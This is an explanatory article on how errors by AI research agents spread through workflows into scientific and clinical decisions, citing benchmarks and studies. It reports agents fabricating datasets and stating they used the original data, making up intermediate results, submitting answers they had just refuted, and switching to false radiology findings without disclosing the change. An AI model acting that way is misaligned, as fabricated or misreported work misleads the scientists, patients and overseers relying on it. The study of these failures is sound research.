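# How Errors by AI Research Agents Reach Scientific Decisions

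## Research agents, scientific workflows and the decisions that rest on them

An AI research agent is software built around a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that uses tools to carry out several steps of a research project. It may search the literature, download data, write and run analysis code, interpret the results, and draft a report or a whole paper. People then use the report to pick the next experiment or choose a drug to test, or they cite the finding in their own work. A mistake by the agent can affect any of these decisions, and it may occur several steps before the agent produces anything a person reads.

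*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, and not a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A chatbot that a scientist prompts line by line does not qualify, because the scientist chooses each step. Agents also differ in how much of the research they cover. *The more you automate, the less you see* divides research into four stages (generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it). Of the seven systems it compares, it marks only the first version of The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, as covering all four.

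### What happens in a run

*The next paradigm in bioinformatics* describes a hypothetical search for existing drugs to treat spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the motor nerves. A supervising agent breaks the goal into subtasks, some done in sequence and some in parallel. One specialised agent queries PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and extracts genes and pathways that modify the disease. Another fetches gene-expression data from public repositories. The plan is then to compare the resulting disease signature with drug databases to find compounds that act on the relevant pathways. A person could supply the goal and read the final list of compounds without opening any of the intermediate tables.

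Laboratories already use such systems on real questions. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which separate agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones. Scientists have used it to look for leukaemia drugs and for treatment targets in liver fibrosis. Asked how certain mobile genetic elements spread between bacterial species, it took two days to reach a hypothesis that matched a still unpublished experimental finding. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, an open-source agent that built a model to predict survival from proteins in blood plasma. Some systems also do physical laboratory work. Researchers at three US national laboratories (Argonne, Oak Ridge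 and Lawrence Berkeley) have developed fully automated, AI-driven materials laboratories, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

### The workflow as a graph

A scientific workflow is the ordered set of steps from data to conclusion, in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones. An artifact is any file or value that a step produces, such as a cleaned table, a fitted parameter or a figure. A directed graph can represent the workflow, with a node for each step and its artifact and an arrow from each artifact to every step that uses it. Following the arrows backwards from an output leads to its ancestors, which are everything its correctness depends on. The graph has no loops, because when an agent redoes a step, the new version of the artifact gets its own node.

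*Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) uses a small workflow to show why the drawing is worth making. The workflow simulates epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It begins with one shared specification, which contains the transmission rates and the starting fractions, and then splits into two branches of three steps each. Each branch simulates an epidemic with its own transmission rate and ends with a summary of the peak's size, its timing and the total number of people infected.

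If the agent copies a starting fraction wrongly into the shared specification, both summaries will be wrong. If the specification is right but the program that solves the equations in one branch runs with too little precision, only that branch's summary will be wrong. The damage from a defect therefore depends more on where it sits in the graph than on how bad it looks. When two outputs share an ancestor, their agreement is weak evidence for either, because one defect can skew both in the same direction. A person who finds a fault and throws away the entire run may also discard good results.

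The graph also changes over time. If someone corrects a source file after a step has used it, everything downstream of that step is still based on the old version, even though those files look the same as before.

### Four properties of an output

Acharya and colleagues distinguish four properties that people conflate when they treat a result as ready for use just because the run has ended and produced a results file.

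| Property | Meaning | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The step ran to its end without failing | It ran on a mistyped parameter |
| Integrity | The file is intact, and the step used the input versions on record | The intact file holds a wrong number |
| Availability | A version of the output exists and someone could use it | The version rests on an outdated input |
| Scientific validity | The value meets the requirements of the task, within a tolerance fixed beforehand | Nothing that the task's requirements cover |

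Only scientific validity makes an output safe to use, and an output can be complete, intact and available without being valid. A valid output may also be unavailable, because an overcautious check can hold back a correct result. A computer can easily confirm completion with an exit code, integrity with a checksum and availability by looking in the folder, but checking validity requires a reference outside the run. Acharya and colleagues built the epidemic workflow task, so they could write a separate program that derives the right answers from known mathematical properties of the model. They used it to test gates that hold back unsafe results. A scientist with a new question has no such answers to check against.

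Validity also depends on what the output is for. A simulated epidemic curve may be accurate enough to estimate the size of the peak but too coarse to estimate its date, so no one can judge whether the file is valid without knowing how it will be used.

Outsiders often lack the material they need to check an agent's work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems, most of them for computational research, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A trace is the full record of what an agent did, including its code, tool calls and outputs. They point out that a finished manuscript is not yet a discovery, because its claim may rest on a weak baseline, a run nobody can repeat, an invented citation, or the best result picked out of many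 attempts.

### Where errors start and where they go

An error can enter in three ways. The agent may carry out the **wrong workflow** by using a faulty input, skipping a necessary correction, or applying a method that does not suit the data. It may **misread a result**, drawing a conclusion that a correct computation does not support, for instance by taking a correlation for a cause. Or it may make an **unsupported claim**, a statement in the report that nobody can trace to supporting work or evidence.

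These errors can occur together in real cases. Undark describes a test by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues of two systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where the researchers had made such scores impossible by deliberately adding noise to the data. Both systems also seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original. Analyzing the made-up data was a wrong workflow, and the statement about the data was an unsupported claim that hid the wrong workflow from anyone who read only the report.

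An error can pass into later steps of the same run, the report, a user's decision, and later research that cites or builds on the result. It can also skip some of these stages. For example, an agent may abandon a promising line of analysis because of a faulty intermediate number that the report never mentions. An error can stop spreading if a later step doesn't use the bad artifact or if somebody notices it. Errors in published research can also find their way back into agents' work, because agents read the literature. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of Co-Scientist's hypotheses depends on published work of mixed quality, so the system risks propagating wrong or irreproducible findings.

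### A worked example: contaminating RNA

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in individual cells, so biologists can see which genes are active in which kinds of cell. The common method traps each cell in its own droplet. Some cells burst during preparation, and some of the RNA they spill, called ambient RNA, ends up in other cells' droplets and is counted as if it belonged to the cells inside. Cargnelli, Nielsen and Madsen (2026) measured this contamination in *Benchmarking computational decontamination of ambient RNA*, using experiments that mixed cells from different species or mouse strains so that stray molecules could be identified. Ambient RNA made up 7.79% of the counted molecules on average in single-cell samples and 11.80% in samples of single nuclei.

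*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research agents, outlines how an agent could interpret such data when its task is to find a gene whose activity is specific to one group of cells.

1. The agent misses the contamination.
2. It sees that a certain gene, call it Gene S, is relatively more abundant in group X, and accepts it as a marker, a gene whose activity identifies that group.
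3. It goes on to call Gene S a functional driver, a gene that makes the cells in group X behave as they do.
4. It proposes follow-up experiments on Gene S, and a laboratory plans its work around them.

This sequence is an illustration. Huang and colleagues did not observe an agent going through all of it, and their benchmark uses separate tasks to score data handling, analysis and hypotheses.

The early part of the chain, though, is easy to produce with real data and no agent. Arora, James and Charoensawan (2025), in *Understanding and mitigating the impact of ambient mRNA contamination*, reanalysed ten blood samples, most of them from dengue patients, with and without a correction for ambient RNA. They looked at T cells, which are immune cells that do not make antibodies. Without the correction, fifteen antibody genes appeared in the top-20 lists of genes that distinguished patients' T cells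 at different stages of infection from those of healthy people. The next step, which looks up the biological processes that a list of genes points to, returned 17 significant processes. Antibody genes contributed to all of them, and one was "B cell mediated immunity", even though the analysis was of T cells.

After correction with a program called CellBender, 13 of the 17 processes disappeared, but the total rose to 191, including interferon responses that earlier studies had reported in T cells. "Immune response" was one of the four that remained. Antibody genes had made it significant before the correction and interferon-related genes did so afterward, so anyone comparing only the names of the processes would have missed the change.

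The software labelled about the same number of cells as T cells with and without the correction, so a check of the cell labels would have found no problem, even though the accompanying gene lists were badly wrong.

An agent could not avoid the problem by always applying a correction, either. After correction with a different program, SoupX, all 17 suspect processes stayed on the list, several with weaker statistical support. When Cargnelli and colleagues ran seven correction methods on uncontaminated control data, the methods removed about as much genuine signal as they did from contaminated data. A person or an agent therefore has to judge whether the data need correcting and whether the correction worked.

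Treating the marker as a driver is a separate mistake. Even with perfectly clean data, higher activity of a gene in group X would not show that the gene causes anything there. To show that, someone has to alter the gene and see what happens. The example therefore contains both a wrong workflow and a misread result. Fixing the workflow would take Gene S off the list and leave nothing to misread, but fixing only the interpretation would leave a false marker in the report, described in more modest language. If the laboratory then silenced Gene S in group X, it would probably see no effect and would have to work out whether the hypothesis, the experiment or the original data were at fault.

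### What makes a use high-stakes

A use of an agent's output is high-stakes when a wrong decision would have serious consequences, would be hard to reverse, and would be discovered only late. The stakes therefore depend on how the output is used. A list of candidate genes is harmless as reading for a lab meeting but much riskier as the basis for a clinical trial.

Acharya and colleagues compare the expected loss from using a result with the loss from holding it back. Let *p* be the probability that the result is invalid, *H* the harm from using an invalid result, and *W* the loss from being left without a valid one. Using the result carries an expected loss of (*H* + *W*) × *p*, because an invalid result does harm and also leaves the need unmet. Holding it back loses *W*, so using it is better only if *p* is below *W* / (*H* + *W*). If the harm is five times the loss, the ratio they chose,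 the result must have less than a one in six chance of being invalid. If the harm is 99 times the loss, the limit falls to one in a hundred. *H* is larger when an error takes longer to notice, because harm accumulates in the meantime, and when some of the harm is irreversible.

How late an error is discovered depends a lot on the field. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that candidate solutions in mathematics and program search can often be verified with very little effort as soon as they exist. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, so the feedback that could expose an error is sparse, noisy and late.

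Co-Scientist's leukaemia work shows how the same faulty hypothesis can do more harm as it moves from the laboratory to patients. Expert oncologists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked drug candidates for laboratory tests on cancer cell lines, and three of the five inhibited the cells' viability. A wrong candidate at this point wastes some reagents and some weeks, and the test exposes the mistake. Gottweis and colleagues state that such tests do not replace preclinical and clinical assessment, since a compound that works in a dish can still fail because of how the body absorbs and processes it, its side effects or the choice of patients. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited efficacy on its own in an earlier trial with heavily pretreated patients. Co-Scientist proposed it as a first-line treatment instead. If the reasoning behind that proposal is faulty, the cell lines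 may not reveal it, and the next chance to discover the error would be a trial in newly diagnosed patients.

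## How an error passes through an agent's later steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before it proposes a drug candidate, and each step can add an error or catch an earlier one. The candidate then goes through only a few stages between the laboratory and a trial.

### The arithmetic of many steps

If each of the *n* steps in a run goes wrong independently with probability *e*, the probability that the whole run is free of error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% per step, that is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty.

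*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of completing it without an error falls to *s*. If a model errs on a fraction *e* of steps, the answer is ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*). A model that errs on 2% of steps has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error, and one that errs on 1% has an even chance of completing about 69.

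Agents sometimes notice earlier mistakes, so suppose each later step catches and corrects an existing error with probability *d*. An error made at step *i* has *n* − *i* steps after it and survives them all with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Adding this up over every step gives the expected number of errors left at the end:

*e* + *e*(1 − *d*) + … + *e*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *e*(1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ) / *d*

For ten steps at 2%, the expected number is 0.20 with no detection, about 0.09 if *d* is 0.2, and about 0.04 if *d* is 0.5. The number keeps growing as runs get longer if there is no detection, but otherwise levels off at *e*/*d*, which is 0.1 when *d* is 0.2.

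When *d* is 0.2, more than half of the errors that remain come from the last three of the ten steps, because few or no steps follow that could catch them. In a research run, those last steps are usually interpretation and writing.

### Where the formulas break down

The second formula gives every error the same chance of discovery, but some errors leave almost nothing that could be noticed at a later step. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent comparing two weather forecasting systems, Aurora and HRES. The agent computed the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a standard measure of how far forecasts are from what happened. Its code crashed on a mismatch between array shapes, and the agent fixed the numerator of the formula but not the denominator, so the code still divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). That made every RMSE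 about 41% too large.

Both systems' RMSE values were inflated by the same factor, so their ratio was still correct, as were the percentages, the count of wins and losses, and the conclusion that Aurora was better. Only the RMSE values themselves were wrong, but the task had asked for those values. The agent reviewed its own work and found no errors. For this error, *d* was close to zero at every later step, and more checks of the same kind would not have helped.

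Errors in different outputs aren't independent either, because several outputs can inherit the same defect, as in the epidemic workflow. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, found that systems often carried their own intermediate values consistently through to the end, even when those values were wrong. A check that the figure, table and text agree would not catch such an error. A second model that checks the first can also miss it if both tend to make the same mistakes.

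In the same benchmark, 936 runs fell short of the strict standard. Of these, 48.2% first failed when selecting or transforming data, and another 30.1% first failed because the code did not run or did not produce the required files. Charts, claims and provenance (the record of which data, code and run produced a result) together accounted for 9.8% of first failures. Counting only first failures favours early stages, since a run with both a bad dataset and a bad conclusion is counted as a data failure. Even so, many of these errors occurred before most of the workflow had been carried out.

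In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records from AI-scientist workflows, errors are even more concentrated at the start. In 68.1% of the 116 runs with at least one error, the first error came at the first tool call. This is partly because the first real action in the test software is usually a tool call.

### Why agents inherit errors

A language model produces new text from the text already in its context, which includes the task, the tool outputs and its own earlier messages. A number that an agent computed at step 3 is part of that context at step 9, usually with no indication of whether anyone has checked it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) includes a run in which an agent made up a result at step 7 and used it at step 8 to search for nearby charging stations. The search would have been a sensible next step if the result had been real.

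Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

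The model's accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, so its risk of error was not constant. The cause could have been the conversation's growing length or the model's own wrong answers accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so a wrong inherited total did not count against it. Accuracy still dropped as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models lost almost no accuracy over a long history without errors, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

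This means that a run with one error tends to accumulate more errors than the second formula predicts. The chance of an error-free run stays the same, because the extra risk begins only after the first error.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for task success makes these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helps. In models without reasoning, deleting the history also reduced the effect, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve it. Many agents now run on reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker today than in the 2025 experiment. The evidence also comes mainly from an artificial task, though Sinha and colleagues report the same problem on more realistic agent benchmarks.

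### An audit with falsified findings

Reasoning doesn't stop an agent from accepting a false statement from another source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four reasoning-enabled Claude models on 20 yes/no questions about radiology images. The agent first answered from the image alone, then answered again after the researchers introduced a false finding, made by negating the true one.

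The false finding reached the agent either as output from an image-analysis tool that the agent chose to call or as a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist. Roy and colleagues counted only the questions that the agent had answered correctly without help, so every switch to the wrong answer replaced a correct one.

| Model | Right from the image alone | Switched after the false tool result | Switched after the false sentence |
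|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The newer models' much better results with the tool overstate their ability to spot a false finding. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool on seven of its 15 questions, so it never saw the false finding on those. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one, so it seems to have mostly ignored the tool. Doing so protects against a broken tool but loses the benefit of a working one. When the same false claim came as a sentence from a radiologist, Opus 5 went along with it on ten of 13 questions.

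It isn't clear why the sentence worked so much better. It carried a human's title, but it also appeared in the conversation as ordinary text that the agent hadn't asked for, and the study didn't test these differences separately.

The agents' written reasons rarely revealed the switch. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape, with no flattening to suggest over-inflated lungs. After the comment attributed to the radiologist, it described the same image as showing over-inflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome shape. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models under test, classify the reasons given for all the wrong switches, grouped by model and condition. In ten of the 11 groups, it found no reason that mentioned a disagreement with the false claim. Someone who read only the second answer would see a confident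 interpretation and have no reason to suspect that the agent had changed its answer.

With an added instruction to check automated findings against the image, switches after a false tool result fell from 15 to 9 for Haiku 4.5 and from 3 to 0 for Sonnet 5. Neither reduction was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This was a small pilot, with fewer than the 251 questions Roy and colleagues had planned to use. All the models came from one company, and the "tool" was a program designed to negate the correct answer. The percentages could easily be off by 20 points. The contrast between the two routes is more reliable, since no model accepted the tool's answer to a question and then rejected the sentence.

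### When several agents share the work

Many research agents are teams of agents, like the earlier example that looks for spinal muscular atrophy drugs. How far an error spreads in a team depends on which agents read which outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares several arrangements. In a pipeline, a bad search result can affect every later step. If a supervising agent checks its workers' reports against independent evidence, the same error may stay with one worker. But if the supervisor passes on a wrong premise, all the workers inherit it. A supervisor can also lose a correct finding by summarising it badly.

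*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In systems where agents work in a chain, the share rose in steps as one agent after another adopted the error. When an agent receives messages from several others at once, their repetitions of the error reinforce one another, even though they all trace back to one source.

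*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, on tasks such as web browsing, financial analysis and software repair. Teams whose members worked separately, with no comparison of their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the execution traces. A factor of 17 therefore does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why a ratio of failure rates could not be so high. If *n* agents each do a separate subtask and nobody checks them, the team's probability of failure is at most *n* times that of one agent. Kim and colleagues' teams had no more than four agents. When Kim and colleagues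 compared the share of failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. After they controlled for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked, error amplification was no longer significantly related to performance.

So the figures support the modest claim that having a coordinator compare results can contain errors better than not comparing them at all. They don't establish how much this matters in research, because none of the six benchmarks is a scientific one.

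### The decisive error and counterfactual replay

Once an error has spread, many steps look wrong. The one to fix is the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the final result right.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, give a precise version. Take a run with steps *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and a wrong final answer. Let *R*(*k*, *s*′) be the new run that results from keeping the steps before *k*, putting *s*′ in place of *s*ₖ, and generating everything after it afresh. The decisive step is then

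*k*\* = min { *k* : *R*(*k*, *s*′) ends in the right answer for some *s*′ }

This procedure is called counterfactual replay. In a made-up example, an agent has to find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

1. It loads a table of 20 treated and 20 untreated patients. One treated patient's reading is missing, and the table has 999 in its place.
2. It cleans the table by deleting blank rows, but leaves the 999.
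3. It calculates the averages, 173 for the treated patients and 140 for the untreated.
4. It concludes that the drug raises blood pressure.

Rewording step 4 does not help as long as the averages are wrong, and repeating the calculation in step 3 on the same table gives the same averages. If the agent deletes the 999 at step 2 and reruns the later steps, the treated average becomes 130 and the conclusion reverses, so the drug now appears to lower blood pressure. A careful agent could also have left out the 999 at step 3, but under the rule the decisive error is at step 2 because that is the earliest step at which a correction works.

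The example also shows a weakness in the formula. At step 1, the agent could have told its software to treat 999 as a missing value, and that would have prevented the wrong result too. Taken literally, the formula therefore attributes the failure to step 1, where the agent did nothing wrong. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by considering only steps that are themselves mistaken.

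Some runs have no single decisive step. If two unrelated errors each spoil the result, correcting only one leaves the answer wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines its target as the smallest set of steps that would give the right answer if corrected together.

Chance also complicates replay, because the later steps are generated afresh and the same model can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. Zhu and colleagues' method depends on this variation, since it compares a successful and a failed run on the same question to find where they diverge. A successful rerun is therefore only weak evidence that the replaced step caused the failure. Rerunning several times with the original step left in place would show how often the agent recovers by chance.

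Replay also takes a lot of computing. Trying one correction at every step of a 50-step run means executing 1,275 steps, and a single step in a scientific workflow may take hours. Zhu and colleagues' pairing narrows the search by starting from a successful run. Another option is to replay only from saved outputs. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) does this with a biomedical research agent. The experiments replace numerical errors that occurred on graphics processors with the correct values in a tool's saved output, then test whether the agent returns to the papers it would have read and cited without the errors.

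### How well automatic methods find the decisive step

Most automatic methods skip the replay and instead have a language model read the trace and judge which correction would have worked. Rafi and colleagues' FALAT first works out how the task should go without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, since a run built on an early error can still be coherent. It then marks suspicious steps and labels how they are linked, for instance whether one step builds on another, corrects it, or leads nowhere. This leaves at most three candidate steps, and the model judges whether fixing each one would recover the right answer.

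Methods for finding the decisive step in a failed run are usually tested on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which experts have marked that step. Its 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from a system that people designed. Many of these are long, and some have more than 100 steps. The other 126 runs come from teams that an algorithm put together. On the hand-crafted runs, FALAT found the exact step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for CHIEF, an earlier method, using the same language model.

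That gap depends heavily on the language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists CHIEF at 29.3% on the same runs, slightly above FALAT. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran CHIEF with three different models on half of the hand-crafted runs and got between 2% and 15%.

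Methods published by October 2026 do somewhat better. Liao and colleagues' EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' SOAP uses a language model's internal signals to score how suspect each step is, then carries those scores back to the earlier steps it drew on. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter called DuoTrace, which picks out the most unusual steps before another method judges what caused the failure. The paper's best result used CORRECT as that second method.

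| Method | Hand-crafted runs | Algorithm-generated runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | 29.1% | 46.0% | not reported |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (Zhang and colleagues) | 31.0% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 32.8% | 50.0% | not reported |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 34.5% | 47.6% | not reported |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

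The order of the methods in this table means little because they use different language models and the test sets are small. On the hand-crafted set, EMFA's lead over CHIEF's best figure comes to about two runs, and SOAP was tested on only 29 runs. On long runs, even the best of these methods identifies the wrong step about two-thirds of the time.

Identifying a step close to the one at fault can still help someone debug a run. DeFA came within three steps of the faulty one in 71.7% of cases. In one of these cases, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the correct table at step 12, mistook the eleventh-place film for the tenth at step 16, and reported five films instead of six at step 19. DeFA linked the three steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

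DeFA reached 80.3% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, in which researchers deliberately injected the errors. A much simpler method, which shows a model the whole trace and asks it to find the faulty step, scored 17.9% on the original benchmark and 69.7% on the new one with the same language model. Injected errors therefore seem to be much easier to find than errors agents make on their own.

Natural errors are hard to locate partly because their consequences can look worse than the errors themselves. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues show a run in which an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. The failed attempts are easier to notice than the click, which looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy in locating errors also tends to fall as traces get longer. Even experts do not always agree on the root cause. In *AgentEval* (2026),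 which covers customer service, data analysis and document processing, pairs of experts gave the same one 81% of the time.

Little of this evidence comes from science. The tasks in Who&When are general, such as answering questions using the web. OpenDiscoveryTrace covers scientific work, but 68.1% of its first errors occur at the first tool call, so a program that always guessed that step would correctly locate that share of them.

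All these methods also start from a run that somebody already knows has failed, and some need more information than that. FAMAS, for example, needs the correct answer. It reruns a task many times and compares the traces, and it found the step in 41.4% of the hand-crafted runs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, more than any other method in the table. A scientist whose new analysis contains a silent error, a mistake that leaves the workflow running and the output looking normal, doesn't have the correct answer or any sign that the run went wrong.

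## Misread results and conclusions that outrun the evidence

Suppose an agent correctly calculates that people in a survey who take a certain vitamin catch fewer colds. It could still misread that result in several ways:

- It passes over evidence against its hypothesis, such as a second table in which the vitamin takers catch just as many colds.
- It states an association as a cause, although people who take vitamins may also sleep more.
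- It turns one case into a general law. The survey covered students in one town, and the report recommends the vitamin to everyone.
- It takes a degenerate output for a success. The takers' column is empty, the software counts zero colds, and the agent reports perfect protection.

Rerunning the code would give the same number each time, so it would not expose any of these mistakes.

### Analysis and interpretation in Kosmos

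Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, works on a dataset and a research goal for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a paper. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three of these reports as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | How the experts checked it | Supported |
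|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Did their own analysis, without seeing Kosmos's code | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the results, which they had to accept as correct | 57.9% |

Because the experts had to accept the results, the last row measures misreading separately from bad data or code.

One of Kosmos's refuted interpretations concerned mice whose bodies had cooled into a state that protects the brain. Lipids containing polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipids in the cooled mice, 30.0% in mice that had the same treatment but were kept warm, and 30.6% in untreated mice. The difference between the cooled and the warm mice was statistically significant, and Kosmos presented it as a mechanism for adapting to cold that could help preserve the membranes' function. The evaluator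 objected that the untreated mice's percentage fell between the other two and that such a small change might have no effect on a membrane. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably scored low on interpretation because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

The percentages are consistent with 11 of 19 interpretive statements being accurate, along with 23 of 28 from the literature and 47 of 55 from data analysis. With only 19 interpretive statements, the 57.9% is a rough figure, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 77%. Kosmos's developer also organised the evaluation. Still, a typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims, and at the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong.

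### Turning traces into graphs

The Kosmos evaluation covers finished statements. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps that lead to a conclusion. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains.

Four of the domains mostly require an agent to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building model surfaces for catalysis, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, determine which ions are in a solution, or work out the layout of a hidden circuit. Planning the synthesis of a molecule falls in between.

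The researchers turned a sample of the traces into graphs.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer.
2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between them, for instance from a hypothesis to the test of it, from a test to the evidence it produced, and from that evidence to any hypothesis it contradicted.
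3. The researchers then searched the graphs for set patterns. Evidence that leads to no judgment or hypothesis counts as ignored. Evidence that leads the agent to replace one hypothesis with another counts as belief revision driven by refutation.

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a hypothesis untested in 53%. They revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

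In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, which show how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position in a molecule. It proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that molecule had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester, but two messages later it submitted that as its final answer, saying that simulations can contain errors. Huang and colleagues likewise found in DISCERN that agents may recognise a problem but not account for it in their conclusions.

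### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored at least one piece of evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. "Evidence" here includes every tool output, even a list of files. Longer runs produce more outputs, so agents have more chances to leave one unused. That may be why the pattern was more common in procedural tasks (82% of traces) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), although agents performed better on the procedural tasks. It may also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and called the most tools, had a far higher rate than GPT-OSS-120B.

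The labelling could also inflate the figure. The labelling model was instructed to leave out an arrow when uncertain, and a missing arrow can make evidence look ignored. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows they reviewed, but they seem to have reviewed only those the model produced, which is a poor way to find the ones it missed.

The 26% has a different weakness: it is a share of all the graphed traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and the agent had no reason to revise it. The closest measure of dismissed counter-evidence is the share of traces with an unrepaired contradiction, in which evidence conflicts with a hypothesis and the agent neither revises it nor offers an alternative.

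| Model | Ignored some evidence | Revised a belief after a refutation | Left a contradiction unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 13% | 8% |

These figures come from an appendix table in Ríos-García and colleagues. The appendix's text gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but only the table is consistent with the headline figure of 26%.

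So agents left a contradiction unresolved in up to a quarter of traces, which is a serious problem for research but a much smaller one than the 68% suggests. The researchers looked for these patterns whether or not the final answer was right, so the percentages do not measure how often bad reasoning produced a wrong conclusion.

### Right results for the wrong reasons

An agent can also reach a result that holds up on its own data and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good answer was already known. It is the fraction of an event's photons that arrive within a short time *W* of the first one:

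*f*(*W*) = (photons arriving less than *W* after the first) / (all photons in the event)

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light from the part of its track that points at the detector all arrives at almost the same time. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. *f* is therefore higher for muons than for electrons when *W* is 1 nanosecond.

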